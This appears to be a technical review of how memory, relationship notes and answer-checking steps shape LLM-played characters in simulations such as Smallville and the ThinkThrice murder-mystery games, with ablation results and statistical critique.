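1. The scaffold gives the model the character's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. For Klaus, the model asked what topic he was passionate about and what his relationship with Maria was.
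2. The scaffold uses each question as a query and fetches the relevant memories, including earlier reflections.
3. The model draws five insights from these memories and cites the numbered records behind each one. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with four records as evidence.
4. The scaffold saves each insight as a new memory with pointers to the records it cites.

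Klaus chose Maria when his memory store included reflections. These described him as passionate about research, and Maria also put a lot of effort into hers, though in a different field. Without reflections, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday, despite their many conversations, but with them she suggested books or software for composing music because he was interested in mathematical composition.

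Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so a character can reach quite abstract conclusions about itself. A wrong conclusion can spread in the same way, though the pointers at least let a developer trace it back to the records it came from.

### The Smallville ablation

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of a two-day simulation to find out how much each kind of memory contributed. Their 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflection. The model answered with the full memory store and with three reduced versions. For comparison, crowdworkers watched a replay of a character's life, looked through its memory store, and wrote answers in the character's voice.

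A hundred raters then each watched a replay of one character and saw all five answers to one question from each area. They ranked the answers by believability. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
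| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The paper also reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full system and the version with no memory. TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much the raters' opinions varied.

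The experiment is good evidence that characters need some memory of what has happened to them. Removing observations lowered the score by 4.43 points, more than removing reflections (3.01) or plans (1.24). But Park and colleagues removed the parts in a fixed order, so they tested plans only in a system without reflections, and observations only in a system without reflections or plans. One of the five areas also consisted of questions that call for reflection, which gave reflections an advantage.

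The ablation doesn't show whether including recency and importance in the retrieval formula helps, because no version retrieved memories by similarity alone or at random. It also had no version that removed only the profile or only the information about the other speaker. The raters judged answers in an interview, so the ablation didn't test how memory affects the questions characters ask each other.

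### What the characters got wrong

The full system still made mistakes. When an interviewer asked Tom Moreno about Isabella's party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with her there if it was happening. The search had found his plan to talk to Isabella at the party but missed the record of him hearing about the party. Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, although somebody had told him that Sam Moore was running.

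Isabella correctly remembered that Sam was a candidate, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Better retrieval wouldn't have helped her, because she already had the right memory and the model embellished it. It could have helped Tom, for example by fetching the invitation along with the plan that depended on it.

Wholly invented memories were rare. Park and colleagues checked 453 answers about whether one character knew of another and found that only six had no basis in the memory store.

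### Saving the character's interpretation

The reflections in Smallville read like an observer's notes, because the model is given a list of statements about Klaus and asked what can be inferred from them. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a character should remember events as that character would understand them. If a user mentions gaming late at night, an ordinary memory system saves only the fact, and a psychologist character later offers stock advice to get more rest. Their system, DualMem, also saves the psychologist's interpretation that the user shows signs of behavioural fatigue.

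DualMem processes a conversation in chunks. For each chunk, a small model reads the character profile and existing memories, extracts new facts, and then writes an interpretation linked to the facts it is based on. The researchers also trained the model on examples with too little evidence for an interpretation, where the correct output was to write none. When a later search finds an interpretation, the scaffold also retrieves the linked facts.

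DualMem was tested on conversations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, in which the relevant facts come up in passing. In one case, Ms. Zhang has missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment, and her neighbours have been avoiding her. Someone later asks a counsellor character why she is reluctant to join community activities. With an ordinary memory system, the counsellor suggested that she might still be recovering. The counsellor using DualMem suggested that she was worried about how people saw her, and proposed talking about how it felt when the neighbours began to avoid her.

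The main test used 32,000-token conversations and ten retrieved memories per question. Recall here is the share of reference items with a close match among those ten memories. GPT-5.1 graded the replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the character.

| | Best or range of eight other systems | DualMem |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Recall of interpretations | 0.41 | 0.73 |
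| Average quality of replies | 3.94–4.01 | 4.16 |

The large gap in interpretations is partly a result of the test's design, since the other systems aren't designed to save any. Reply quality is a fairer comparison, and the gain there is modest. Replies averaged 3.76 even without memory.

Most of that gain seems to come from training. Before training, DualMem averaged 4.02, about the same as the best of the other systems. It built its memories with a 4-billion-parameter model, while most of the others used one with 685 billion. Prompting two of the other systems to also write interpretations raised their averages by 0.09 and 0.05. After training, removing either half of DualMem's memory lowered its average, to 4.01 without interpretations and 4.00 without facts.

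GPT-5.1 also supplied the rewards during training, so the model might have learned to produce responses that this judge in particular scores highly. The available checks make this less likely. Gemini-3-Pro gave nearly the same scores, and DualMem kept a lead of 0.20 on new conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Interpretations can also introduce errors. One character, a restorer of ancient manuscripts, happened to notice that an old account book was deteriorating, and separately handled some koi before buying them. DualMem inferred that the restorer likes to learn through direct physical contact. This fits the koi purchase but not the chance discovery of the damaged book, and once saved, it can affect later replies. In another case, the system retrieved a good interpretation, but the role-playing model did not use it and gave bland advice on both sides of the question.

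### Searching a long character document

Retrieval can also draw on a profile that is too long for the prompt. In *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CharacterRAG from documents about 15 fictional characters. The documents average about 65,000 written characters each. The scaffold has to cut such a document into chunks before searching it, and fixed-length chunks may separate a sentence from the context that explains it.

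The AMADEUS method sets the chunk length to that of the longest paragraph in the character's document and overlaps neighbouring chunks by half. It also adds the original headings to each chunk, so that a fight scene keeps the name of its story arc. A language model then goes through up to 30 chunks, starting with the most similar to the question, and keeps two that indicate how the character would answer. If someone asks whether Megumin keeps her room tidy and the document doesn't mention it, a passage showing that she is diligent can still suggest an answer.

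On 450 factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 49.56% right without the documents, 91.33% with plain retrieval and 92.67% with AMADEUS. AMADEUS therefore got only six more questions right than plain retrieval, so nearly all the benefit came from having a document to search rather than from how the method split it. With two smaller models, AMADEUS beat plain retrieval by 1.6 and 0.5 percentage points.

AMADEUS may be more useful when the document has no direct answer. The researchers gave the characters personality questionnaires and compared the results with the Myers-Briggs types fans had voted for. AMADEUS matched 85% of the letters in those types, while a method that adds web searches matched 68% and one that builds a graph of the document matched 65%. The comparison leaves out plain retrieval, which was the strongest alternative on the factual questions.

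### Having a memory and using it

A character can have the right memory in its prompt and still fail to act on it. Of the twelve characters invited to Isabella's party, seven didn't come. Three said they had other commitments. The other four told the interviewer they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

Jia and colleagues measured this gap with 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations in which a memory ought to shape the reply. A reply could pass without mentioning the past, for instance by keeping a distance the user had once asked for, but generic sympathy didn't pass. When they placed the correct memories directly in the prompt, the model answered 96.67% of the questions correctly but passed only 50.65% of the situations. It passed just 20% of those that depended on recognising which of the user's preferences applied.

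The MindMem system keeps running notes on the character, the user and their relationship, each linked to the conversations it came from. Before every reply, a small model reads the notes and the search results, writes down what the user seems to need, and selects the relevant notes. The scaffold then follows the links from those notes to the original conversations. In the earlier example, a note about the coming interview leads to the conversations that the similarity search missed.

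MindMem handled 59.03% of the situations, 24 percentage points more than the best competing memory system. It also did better than the prompt with the correct memories, although it answered fewer of the direct questions (82.58%). Its lead over that prompt probably comes from its written interpretation and its notes, since the prompt already contained the right facts.

Another approach is to train the role-playing model itself to use the memories the scaffold retrieves. In *PsyMem*, Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) first trained two small models on dialogue from novels, then trained them with retrieved memories in the prompt. They mixed in irrelevant memories so that the models would learn to ignore them. They tested the models on characters from novels published after June 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

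| Memory score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before role-play training | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Trained without memories | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Trained with memories | 90.2 | 91.8 |

Most of the large jump between the last two rows comes from regaining performance that the models had lost, apparently because training on role-play alone had taught them to ignore their memories. Compared with the original models, the gains were 7.0 and 6.2 points, and GPT-4o scored 94.4 with no special training. Developers who train a model to sound like a character can therefore make it worse at remembering what happened to that character.

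### Selection when the prompt can be very long

Some current models accept a million tokens or more, so a developer could put a character's entire history in the prompt. Sheverev and colleagues give several reasons not to. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, and rereading the whole history for every reply is slow and expensive. A full history also contains outdated facts. If a user once lived in Berlin and has moved to Lisbon, the system needs a way to determine which city is current.

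Their own experiment, which used scientific papers instead of dialogue, complicates the case for selection. A system called Graphiti scored highest on one test when it returned up to 2.6 million characters of text per question, but it ranked last when the researchers limited every system to about 30,000 characters. This suggests that a long prompt can work better than a poor selection, though the model has to process much more text.

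Most lines of dialogue need very little of the past. In *MemRole* (2026), a dataset of 181,137 dialogue turns from 75 novels, a turn draws on 0.721 memories on average, and 65% of the turns that use any memory combine several. This means at least 56% of turns use no memories. A system that always retrieves five records will therefore often supply material that the character has no reason to mention, and including the whole history in the prompt will do so on every turn.

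This matters more in longer stories. The Sunshine mystery is short enough for a current model to read one suspect's script and everything said during the game at once. A companion character that talks to the same person every day for a year has far more dialogue to sort through, and much of the information in it will have changed since the first conversation.

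## What the model is told about the person it is talking to

People talk differently to a parent, a customer and a police officer, even about the same events. For a model to do this in character, the prompt has to identify the other speaker and describe the character's relationship to them. Some scaffolds derive this information from the character's memories, while others take it from the profile or from what the user types.

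### John's view of Eddy and Eddy's view of John

In Smallville, the model's information about the other character came from two memory searches, which the scaffold ran when one character noticed another. One used the query "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" The model answered both queries from the retrieved memories, and the scaffold combined the answers into a short summary.

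Park and colleagues show the whole process in one example. John Lin has come home early from work and sees his son Eddy out on a walk. John's summary contains the facts that Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for his music class, and likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music. Given this summary, the model outputs that John could ask about the composition. The scaffold adds that intention to the prompt, and the model writes John's line: "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

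The scaffold then treats John's line as an event Eddy has noticed and builds a separate summary from Eddy's memories. In that summary, John is Eddy's caring father, who is interested in Eddy's school work and knows about the composition. Eddy replies, "Hey Dad, it's going well," and adds that walks around the garden have been clearing his head and giving him inspiration.

Eddy's summary identifies John as his father, so Eddy calls him Dad. It also notes that John knows about the piece, so Eddy can report his progress without explaining what he is composing. John's summary gave him something specific to ask about. With only "Eddy is John's son" in the prompt, he would probably have asked a question any father might ask.

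Each character has a separate summary, so two characters' summaries can differ. Maria Lopez's description included a secret crush on Klaus Mueller, so a search of her memories could return it, but a search of his would not unless somebody had told him. The summaries also change as characters get to know each other. Sam Moore and Latoya Williams are strangers until they meet in the park, where Latoya mentions a photography project. In a later conversation, Sam asks her how it is going.

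### Host or partner

In ThinkThrice, the note in Boatman Wang's prompt either identifies the other speaker as the host or summarizes Wang's smuggling partnership with Mate Zhang. Wu and colleagues include their prompts for answering, asking, voting and checking answers, but not one for writing the note. The partnership note includes "according to the context", which suggests that a language model wrote it from a longer text, most likely Wang's script. The note about the host could be a fixed sentence.

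If the partnership note came from the script, it gave the model no new facts, because the same prompt contains the script. It also left out Wang's regret and the stranger's offer to help him get rid of Mate Zhang, so someone who read only the note would think the partnership was going well. But the note can single out one relationship from a long script and repeat it near the end of the prompt, just before the instruction to speak, which may have helped GPT-3.5.

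The slot holds only one relationship at a time, which is awkward when several people are listening. In a sample game from Wu and colleagues, Wang tells the host that he kept his involvement in the drug trade secret so that his daughter-in-law, Dr. Ling, wouldn't find out. Dr. Ling is another player and hears him say it. The rules require Wang to be honest, but a real person would at least be embarrassed to explain this in front of her. A relationships field covering everyone present, like the one in Xu and colleagues' profiles, would tell the model that Dr. Ling is there too.

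### Giving a human user a relationship

A human user starts with no history in the story, so someone has to supply one. In Smallville, users specified who the character should take them to be. When a user posing as a news reporter asked who was running for office, the character John replied that he and his friends Yuriko and Tom had been discussing Sam Moore and had all agreed to vote for him. Many people would hesitate to tell a reporter how their friends plan to vote, but John's answer shows no sign that the reporter label made him more careful.

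Users could also speak as the character's "inner voice", which made the character more likely to treat a statement as an instruction. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The same sentence from a reporter would have been a rumour or a strange prediction. The inner voice is convenient for directing a story, but a game developer would want to keep it from ordinary players, who could use it to make a suspect confess.

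A third option was for the user to enter the town as a resident or as a visitor with no past there. The other characters treated the user's character like any other, so a visitor's relationships developed from what the residents remembered.

On companion services, the relationship often comes from the character's profile, or card, which may describe the user as well as the character. Zhang and colleagues used two prompts to create such relationships for the simulated users in their tests of whole sessions. If the card describes the user, a model turns that description into a first-person persona of up to 80 words, including the relationship. For example, "the user is the captain's sister" would become "I am the captain's sister". Otherwise, the model invents someone with their own personality who knows the character's basic background.

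The persona then goes to only one side of the conversation:

- user's line: uₜ ~ π_user(· | P_U, Hₜ₋₁)
- character's reply: aₜ ~ π_character(· | P_C, Hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here P_U is the user's persona, P_C is the character's profile, H is the conversation so far, and "~" means that the model on the right generates the line on the left. The character's model never receives P_U, though it still has any description of the user that the card contains. If the user is invented, the character's model can get information about them only from the conversation, whereas the model simulating the user is given the character's whole profile.

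In one of the printed sessions, for example, the character is Arthur Morgan, an outlaw in the American West, and the user is a calm traveller who happens to meet him in the wilderness. Within about ten turns, Arthur calls the traveller "friend", "stranger" and "brother", in that order. This is acceptable for an outlaw by a campfire, but it would be a fault in a character who was supposed to be the user's estranged sister.

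Xu and colleagues also allow the user's profile to be partly blank, and the model can fill the gap through a reasoning step before each reply. It first infers the other speaker's intent and apparent state of mind. It then works out how the character would feel about this and how much of the feeling to show, and picks a short-term aim, such as to comfort, provoke or deflect. From this, the model can infer that the speaker is angry, but not that the speaker and the character were once married.

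### Trust and disclosure

The relationship matters most when a character has something to hide. In an invented example, Mate Zhang asks Wang whether anyone else knows about the deliveries. Even if the script stays the same, the note about Mate Zhang can change what Wang reveals and what he tries to find out. If the note describes Mate Zhang as a trusted partner, Wang might admit that a stranger has approached him and ask what Mate Zhang has told the others. If it describes Mate Zhang as someone who wants to be rid of Wang, Wang might say that nobody knows anything and ask where Mate Zhang was that night.

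Several research projects vary the relationship between speakers, but none of those below changes only the relationship note. In SOTOPIA, a test of social skills that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues released in 2023, two characters with private goals talk to each other, and their relationship determines how much of the other's profile each model receives. Friends, romantic partners and relatives see everything except secrets, acquaintances see a few public details such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing. This design is sensible, since people know more about their friends, but it means that a comparison between friends and strangers changes both the relationship and the amount of information in the prompt.

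The Harry Potter Dialogue dataset, which Nuo Chen and colleagues first released in 2022, contains conversations from the novels with annotations about the speakers. These annotations include Harry's relationship with each person, scored for familiarity and affection, and they change as the story goes on. Ron, for example, is a stranger when Harry meets him on the train but soon becomes his best friend. The dataset is useful for training a model to take relationships into account, or for checking whether it does. But Harry's conversations with Ron and with Draco Malfoy also differ in subject, setting and what has just happened, so the dialogues alone can't show how much of the difference in what he says comes from the relationship.

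*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested ordinary assistants by keeping the question the same and adding a sentence about the relationship. Some sentences expressed closeness ("There's an ease between us that I appreciate"), some treated the model as a tool under the user's authority, and others presented the user as the less knowledgeable party. This is closer to a controlled comparison. But the added sentence was part of the user's message, where a reader might take it as flattery or a passing mood, and the model was answering as an assistant, with no character's secrets to protect.

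*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied relationships in Werewolf, a game in which two of the seven players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. After each day, every player rates how reliable the others are on a scale from 1 to 10. Among remarks that could offend the listener, such as accusations and disagreements, players softened 5% when they trusted the listener least, 11% at middling trust and 33% when they trusted the listener most. This is only a correlation, and part of it may arise because players say different things to people they trust, since recommending a plan to an ally is easier to do gently than accusing a suspect.

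Li and colleagues also tested whether a player's tone affects the other players. They rewrote a player's lines to be blunter or more polite, tried to keep the content the same, and replayed the day. The other players' trust in the speaker didn't change, and no effect on their votes or night actions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. So a relationship note that only made a character more courteous might not affect the other characters much in a game like this.

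Changing how a remark is made without changing its meaning is hard. Two of the researchers compared samples of the rewrites with the originals. When the rewriting model had to turn a direct remark into a hint, both judged that the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases.

### Testing the note by itself

Neither of the two founding systems was tested with only the relationship note removed, so their results don't show the note's separate effect. Wu and colleagues compared versions with and without retrieved memories, and with and without the steps that complete and check an answer, but didn't report a version without the note.

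A direct test would run the same scene twice with the same character, profile, retrieved memories and last line from the other speaker, changing only the relationship note. Both notes should contain the same facts and differ only in attitude, for example "You have worked with him for ten years and you trust him" and "You have worked with him for ten years and you can't stand him". A grader who hasn't seen the notes would then record whether the character reveals a particular secret in each run.

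These numbers are invented to illustrate the analysis. In 20 of 100 scenes, the character reveals the secret with the friendly note but not with the hostile one, and the reverse happens in 5.

| | Reveals it with the hostile note | Keeps it with the hostile note |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals it with the friendly note | 10 | 20 |
| Keeps it with the friendly note | 5 | 65 |

The character reveals the secret in 30% of scenes with the friendly note and 15% with the hostile one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 75 scenes in which the note made no difference to the outcome. It asks whether the other 25 could plausibly be an even split:

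χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 15² / 25 = 9

Here b and c are the numbers of scenes that changed in each direction. If the note had no effect, a value of 9 or more would occur about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003). The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 24.

Some of those 25 scenes would have changed anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Li and colleagues replayed days of Werewolf with nothing rewritten, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Such random changes should favour each note about equally often, but they can hide a small effect. Running each note twice would show how much changes by chance.

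The test also assumes that the scenes are independent. A hundred scenes with the same four suspects are not, since one talkative Dr. Ling could account for most of the disclosures. Li and colleagues treated each of their 30 games as a unit, although the games contained 289 combinations of player and day. The p-value must also be corrected for the number of outcomes measured. With fifteen outcomes, such as disclosures, forms of address, questions and tone, the correction that Li and colleagues used would multiply the smallest p-value by fifteen. The p-value in the invented example would then rise to about 0.04, which is much less convincing.

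The Sunshine mystery would be a poor choice for this test. Wang's script describes Mate Zhang as the man who pays him, so a note describing open hostility would fit poorly with the rest of the prompt, and the test would partly measure which text the model follows. The civilians' duty to answer honestly would also push Wang to disclose what he knows, whichever note the model is given. The test needs scenes in which two people's shared history could have made them either friends or enemies, and in which the character is free to keep quiet.

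Adding a version with no note would help show developers whether a correct note improves on a profile and memories that already describe the relationship. Different answers to a friendly note and a hostile note show that the model uses the notes, but not whether it needs them. Xu and colleagues' entropy measure could help with this comparison if the note were removed instead of the profile. In Eddy's reply to his father, it might show a large change in the model's certainty at "Dad" and hardly any at "it's going well".

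## How a draft answer is completed and checked

In ThinkThrice, the model's first answer is a draft. The scaffold finds relevant facts that the draft leaves out, has the model add them, and compares the result with the character's script. Wu and colleagues added these steps because the players can ask only a few questions before the vote, and a vague or false answer wastes one.

### From first draft to final answer

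The best-documented example is Secretary Wen's introduction. The host asks her to introduce herself, describe Boss Yang and her relationship with him, and give a detailed timeline of the day.

1. The model writes a draft from the usual prompt. Wen says that she stole a bottle of poison and a syringe at about 18:30, entered Boss Yang's cabin through the ventilation duct at about 22:20, and witnessed his death.
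2. The model splits the host's request into three smaller ones.
3. It turns Wen's script for the day into a list of short facts with times, and marks which of them help to answer each request.
4. It marks which of these facts the draft already contains. A fact counts only if the draft gives both the time and the action. Wen's draft leaves out, for example, that she asked Dr. Ling for information about Mate Zhang at 18:10.
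5. It rewrites the draft to include the missing facts. Wen now adds the talk with Dr. Ling, her arrival at the vent of Boss Yang's cabin at 22:40, and her return through the duct at 23:00.
6. It splits the new answer into separate claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
7. It compares each claim with the script and marks it correct or incorrect. A claim without a time counts as incorrect even if it is true.

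Wu and colleagues call the additions self-refinement and the comparison self-verification. The scaffold releases an answer that meets three thresholds, which are stricter for the host's questions:

| Threshold | Question from the host | Question from another player |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Number of correct facts | 4 | 1 |
| Length in words | 350 | 30 |

The games are in Chinese, so "words" here probably means characters. If an answer falls short, the model tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. If every attempt falls short, the scaffold uses the highest-scoring one. The extra model calls were affordable even in 2023, since playing the Sunshine mystery with up to three attempts per answer cost $2.16.

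An answer can meet the thresholds and still contain errors. In Wen's rewritten introduction, she witnesses Boss Yang's death at 22:20 and then sees him taking a bath at 22:40. She apparently only entered the duct at 22:20. The rewriting step added the bath without correcting the claim about his death. If the other four timed claims are correct, the answer has the four correct facts it needs and an accuracy of 0.8, so it can pass even if the comparison catches this mistake.

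The comparison also covers only the day's timeline. The instructions tell the model to ignore everything else in the answer, so an invented friendship or motive doesn't count against the answer.

### The scoring formula

The score that chooses among failed attempts is a simple sum:

score = accuracy + correct facts + correct facts with times + length / 200

Suppose that five of an answer's six claims are correct, which is an accuracy of about 0.8. Three of the five include a time, and the answer is 400 words long:

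0.8 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.8

Removing the false claim would raise the accuracy to 1, but if the answer also became 50 words shorter, its score would fall slightly, to 1 + 5 + 3 + 1.75 = 10.75. One more correct fact with a time adds 2 points, while accuracy contributes at most 1. A 400-word answer with ten correct timed facts and ten false claims would score 0.5 + 10 + 10 + 2 = 22.5.

The formula therefore gives higher scores to answers that tell more and hardly penalises errors. It applies only when every attempt has failed, which limits its effect, but the thresholds also favour a talkative character. If a suspect had slept in his cabin all evening and said so in one sentence, his answer to the host would fail.

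Human players may not want this much detail. In *Questioning the Unknown*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had people play murder mysteries with language models and found that earlier systems bored the players with long, repetitive dialogue.

### Effects on what the players learn

Wu and colleagues tested ThinkThrice on four games, with GPT-3.5 playing the characters. They then asked the characters factual questions, such as when Dr. Ling met Mate Zhang, about their own and one another's scripts, with 40 questions for each script. Accuracy on questions about other players was 0.293 without memory, 0.394 with retrieved memories, and 0.509 with all the checks and up to three attempts. Completing and checking the answers added about as much accuracy as memory did. Accuracy on questions about the character's own script stayed between 0.734 and 0.765, which is roughly the most one could expect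 from GPT-3.5, because the script was already in the prompt.

The table shows what each step added:

| | Own script | Murderer's script | All other players' scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.764 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Retrieved memories | 0.734 | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| With refinement | 0.735 | 0.447 | 0.473 |
| With verification, one attempt | 0.765 | 0.572 | 0.498 |
| With verification, up to three attempts | 0.760 | 0.52 | 0.509 |

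Most of the gain after memory comes from refinement, which adds 0.079. Verification adds 0.025 with one attempt and another 0.011 with three. These two gains may be due to chance, since accuracy about the character's own script varies by 0.03 between rows for no obvious reason. If "one attempt" means that the model writes only one answer, there is no alternative to select, so verification cannot have caused the 0.025 gain. The players therefore seem to have learned more mainly because the others told them more, and there is little evidence that checking for false claims helped.

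The test also suits refinement, because half of the questions about each character came from the timeline of the day, which is the material that refinement adds.

Wu and colleagues asked a native Chinese speaker to rate 100 introductions, 20 from each of the five versions, without revealing which version had produced them. The full system with up to three attempts scored highest for naturalness, authenticity and informativeness. The annotator didn't penalise a murderer for leaving out incriminating facts, whereas the scoring formula gives every character more points for more facts. Only one person rated the introductions, and no other output was rated, so the ratings provide little evidence of how the characters come across under questioning.

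With the full system, the civilians also won most often and the murderer received the largest share of the votes. But the experiments used only four scripts, and the murderer may have helped the civilians, because the prompts for refinement and verification make no exception for that player. In the table, accuracy about the murderer's script rises from 0.391 with memory alone to 0.52 with the full system, so the murderer seems to have disclosed more too.

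Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the murderer the same scaffold in every comparison. They ran ThinkThrice on twelve games, again with GPT-3.5. A conviction required at least half of the votes. In the four games with seven or more players, civilians using ThinkThrice never won. Civilians using other methods won a few of these games, but no method did well.

### From facts to deductions

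Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee that a character can solve the case, so Wu and colleagues wrote 56 inferential questions whose answers aren't in any single script. One is who most likely made the thumping that Dr. Ling heard on her way to Boss Yang's cabin. The answer is Secretary Wen, because she was leaving through the ventilation duct at 23:00, just as Dr. Ling set out through it.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer these questions with different amounts of information. Both models did better with more, and the full ThinkThrice system came closest to the results with every script in the prompt. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With the same information, GPT-4 was at least twice as accurate as GPT-3.5. When given all the scripts, GPT-4 reached nearly 70% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 still did poorly.

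A second measure counted an answer only if the model's reasoning was also sound. In the case of the thumping, the character with the full system lacked the exact time Wen was in the duct, so it could offer only a plausible argument. The rewriting step had added that detail to Wen's printed introduction, but evidently it doesn't always reach the other players.

### When a full answer gives away a secret

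Boatman Wang follows the rules for civilians when he admits in his introduction that he took part in the smuggling. In most other stories this would be a failure, because a smuggler wouldn't confess to a room full of people before anyone accused him.

Wang's printed introduction is a first draft, and the later steps would add to it. It gives only one time, 19:40, so it can't contain the four correct facts that an answer to the host needs. Refinement would add what he did on the day of the death and when. Wang also leaves out the stranger's offer to help him get rid of Mate Zhang, but refinement wouldn't add that, because it happened on a different day. The other players would probably learn more from the offer than from another entry in his timeline.

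These steps do not distinguish a fact that the model overlooked from one that the character would hide. Wen's rewritten answer also reveals that she gave the syringe and poison to her subordinates to dispose of, to avoid leaving traces. For the murderer, the same procedure would treat the killing as a missing fact and a false alibi as an error. A developer who wanted suspects to keep secrets would have to label those secrets in the profile and exclude them from the facts to be added. The scaffold would also have to check a liar's answers against a cover story to keep the lies consistent.

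Models can give secrets away without any such encouragement. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest in which teams built players for social games, including Mafia, where a few players have a secret role. One team used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and at first generated each reply with a single call to the model. Its Mafia players often revealed their role in public. Later versions separated private reasoning from the public reply.

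More steps don't always help a small model, however. Another team in the contest added memory and deduction to the same model, and its win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. The rate rose to 45.0% after the team trained the model on games generated by a larger one.

### Deciding what to say before how to say it

ThinkThrice checks the content of an answer but has no separate step for the character's voice. Zhan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Matching*, treat content and voice as separate tasks and divide the work into three stages:

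- **Plain answer:** The model answers from the character's personality and background without imitating the character's speech.
- **Memory check:** The model looks for possible factual errors in this answer, turns them into search terms, and uses the results to correct the answer or add detail. The search covers the whole book, including scenes the character never witnessed.
- **Style:** The model rewrites the answer piece by piece, imitating similar lines that the character speaks in the book.

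This takes more computation but no training. Zhan and colleagues tested it with six characters from novels, including Hermione Granger and Elizabeth Bennet. Twelve general readers and five linguistics experts rated conversations of four to six rounds on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Persona (readers / experts) | Knowledge (readers / experts) | Conversation (readers / experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 6.50 / 5.43 | 6.57 / 7.37 | 6.43 / 6.00 |
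| Qwen3-32B with Test-Time-Matching | 7.26 / 6.43 | 7.49 / 7.60 | 7.07 / 6.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.99 / 6.10 | 7.38 / 7.47 | 6.99 / 6.40 |

Test-Time-Matching improved every rating of Qwen3-32B, most of all the experts' ratings of persona. But with so few raters and characters, its small lead over Gemini means little. The experts also preferred Gemini's conversations, and raters complained that Test-Time-Matching's long replies were tiring to read. The memory check had added many details, which made the replies unnatural as everyday conversation. Zhan and colleagues suggest summarising the answer after the memory check. They also found that checking memory for every line can add irrelevant facts or repeat information, so a scaffold should probably skip the search when a reply doesn't need it.

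A separate test measured only style. Participants tried to pick out the generated line among real lines by the same character. They picked the line from Test-Time-Matching in 78 of 504 attempts (15.5%) and the line from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, in 125 of 504 (24.8%). If each set contained three real lines and one generated line, guessing would give 25%. Participants would then have done no better than guessing against the ordinary model, at least on single lines, and would have picked the average real line more often than the one from Test-Time-Matching.

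Because the style stage comes last, nothing checks the finished line against the facts. Zhan and colleagues noticed that the model can change a sentence's meaning when it has too few of the character's lines to imitate. In a murder mystery, this could change an alibi. ThinkThrice is safer because it makes its comparison after the rewriting. Zhan and colleagues also compare only their whole method with other systems, so their experiments don't show whether separating content from style caused the improvement or whether access to the book was enough.

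### Training the model to reason about its role first

Developers can train the model to think about the role before it writes a draft, instead of repairing the draft afterwards. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model first choose what the reply should focus on. The model picks from ten labels, including knowledge, worldview, emotion, memory and style, and adds a short description to each one it picks. It then writes the character's line.

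Three rewards guide the training. The first checks whether the model chose the same labels as the reference data. The second measures how many words its descriptions share with the reference descriptions, and the third compares its reply with a reference reply in a similar way. Some characters earn high rewards more easily than others, so the method first rescales each reward by its average and spread among similar characters. It then combines them:

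R = 0.4 × labels + 0.2 × descriptions + 0.2 × reply

With only 650 training examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the CharacterBench test rose from 3.726 to 3.832, whereas ordinary training on example replies lowered it to 3.589. The largest gain was in remembering the conversation, from 3.938 to 4.444. Factual accuracy rose from 2.356 to 2.688, but human-likeness fell slightly, from 3.120 to 3.030. Without the rewards for labels and descriptions, the average rose only to 3.777, so these rewards account for about half of the improvement.

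The ten labels match the qualities that CharacterBench measures, and the training examples came from the same source, which may have made that test easier. SocialBench, which tests social understanding, is a better test because Tang and colleagues didn't use it for training. The model's score on SocialBench rose from 0.727 to 0.769. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained less, rising from 0.633 to 0.645.

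In one published example, the model plays Xiaoming, a young woman who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City. A user asks why she has no time to travel if she works for herself. The model notes under "emotion" that she is unwilling to explain, and under "engagement" that she should encourage the user to continue. She replies that she has to look after her business and that it isn't that flexible. This fits her unwillingness to explain but doesn't encourage the user to continue. The model receives separate rewards for the notes and the reply, so it can earn both even if the reply doesn't follow from the notes.

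Still, a note such as "unwilling to explain" lets the model decide that a character should hold something back. ThinkThrice has no equivalent, so if Wen were unwilling to explain what became of the syringe, its refinement step would put the explanation back in.

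## How a character decides whom to ask and what to ask

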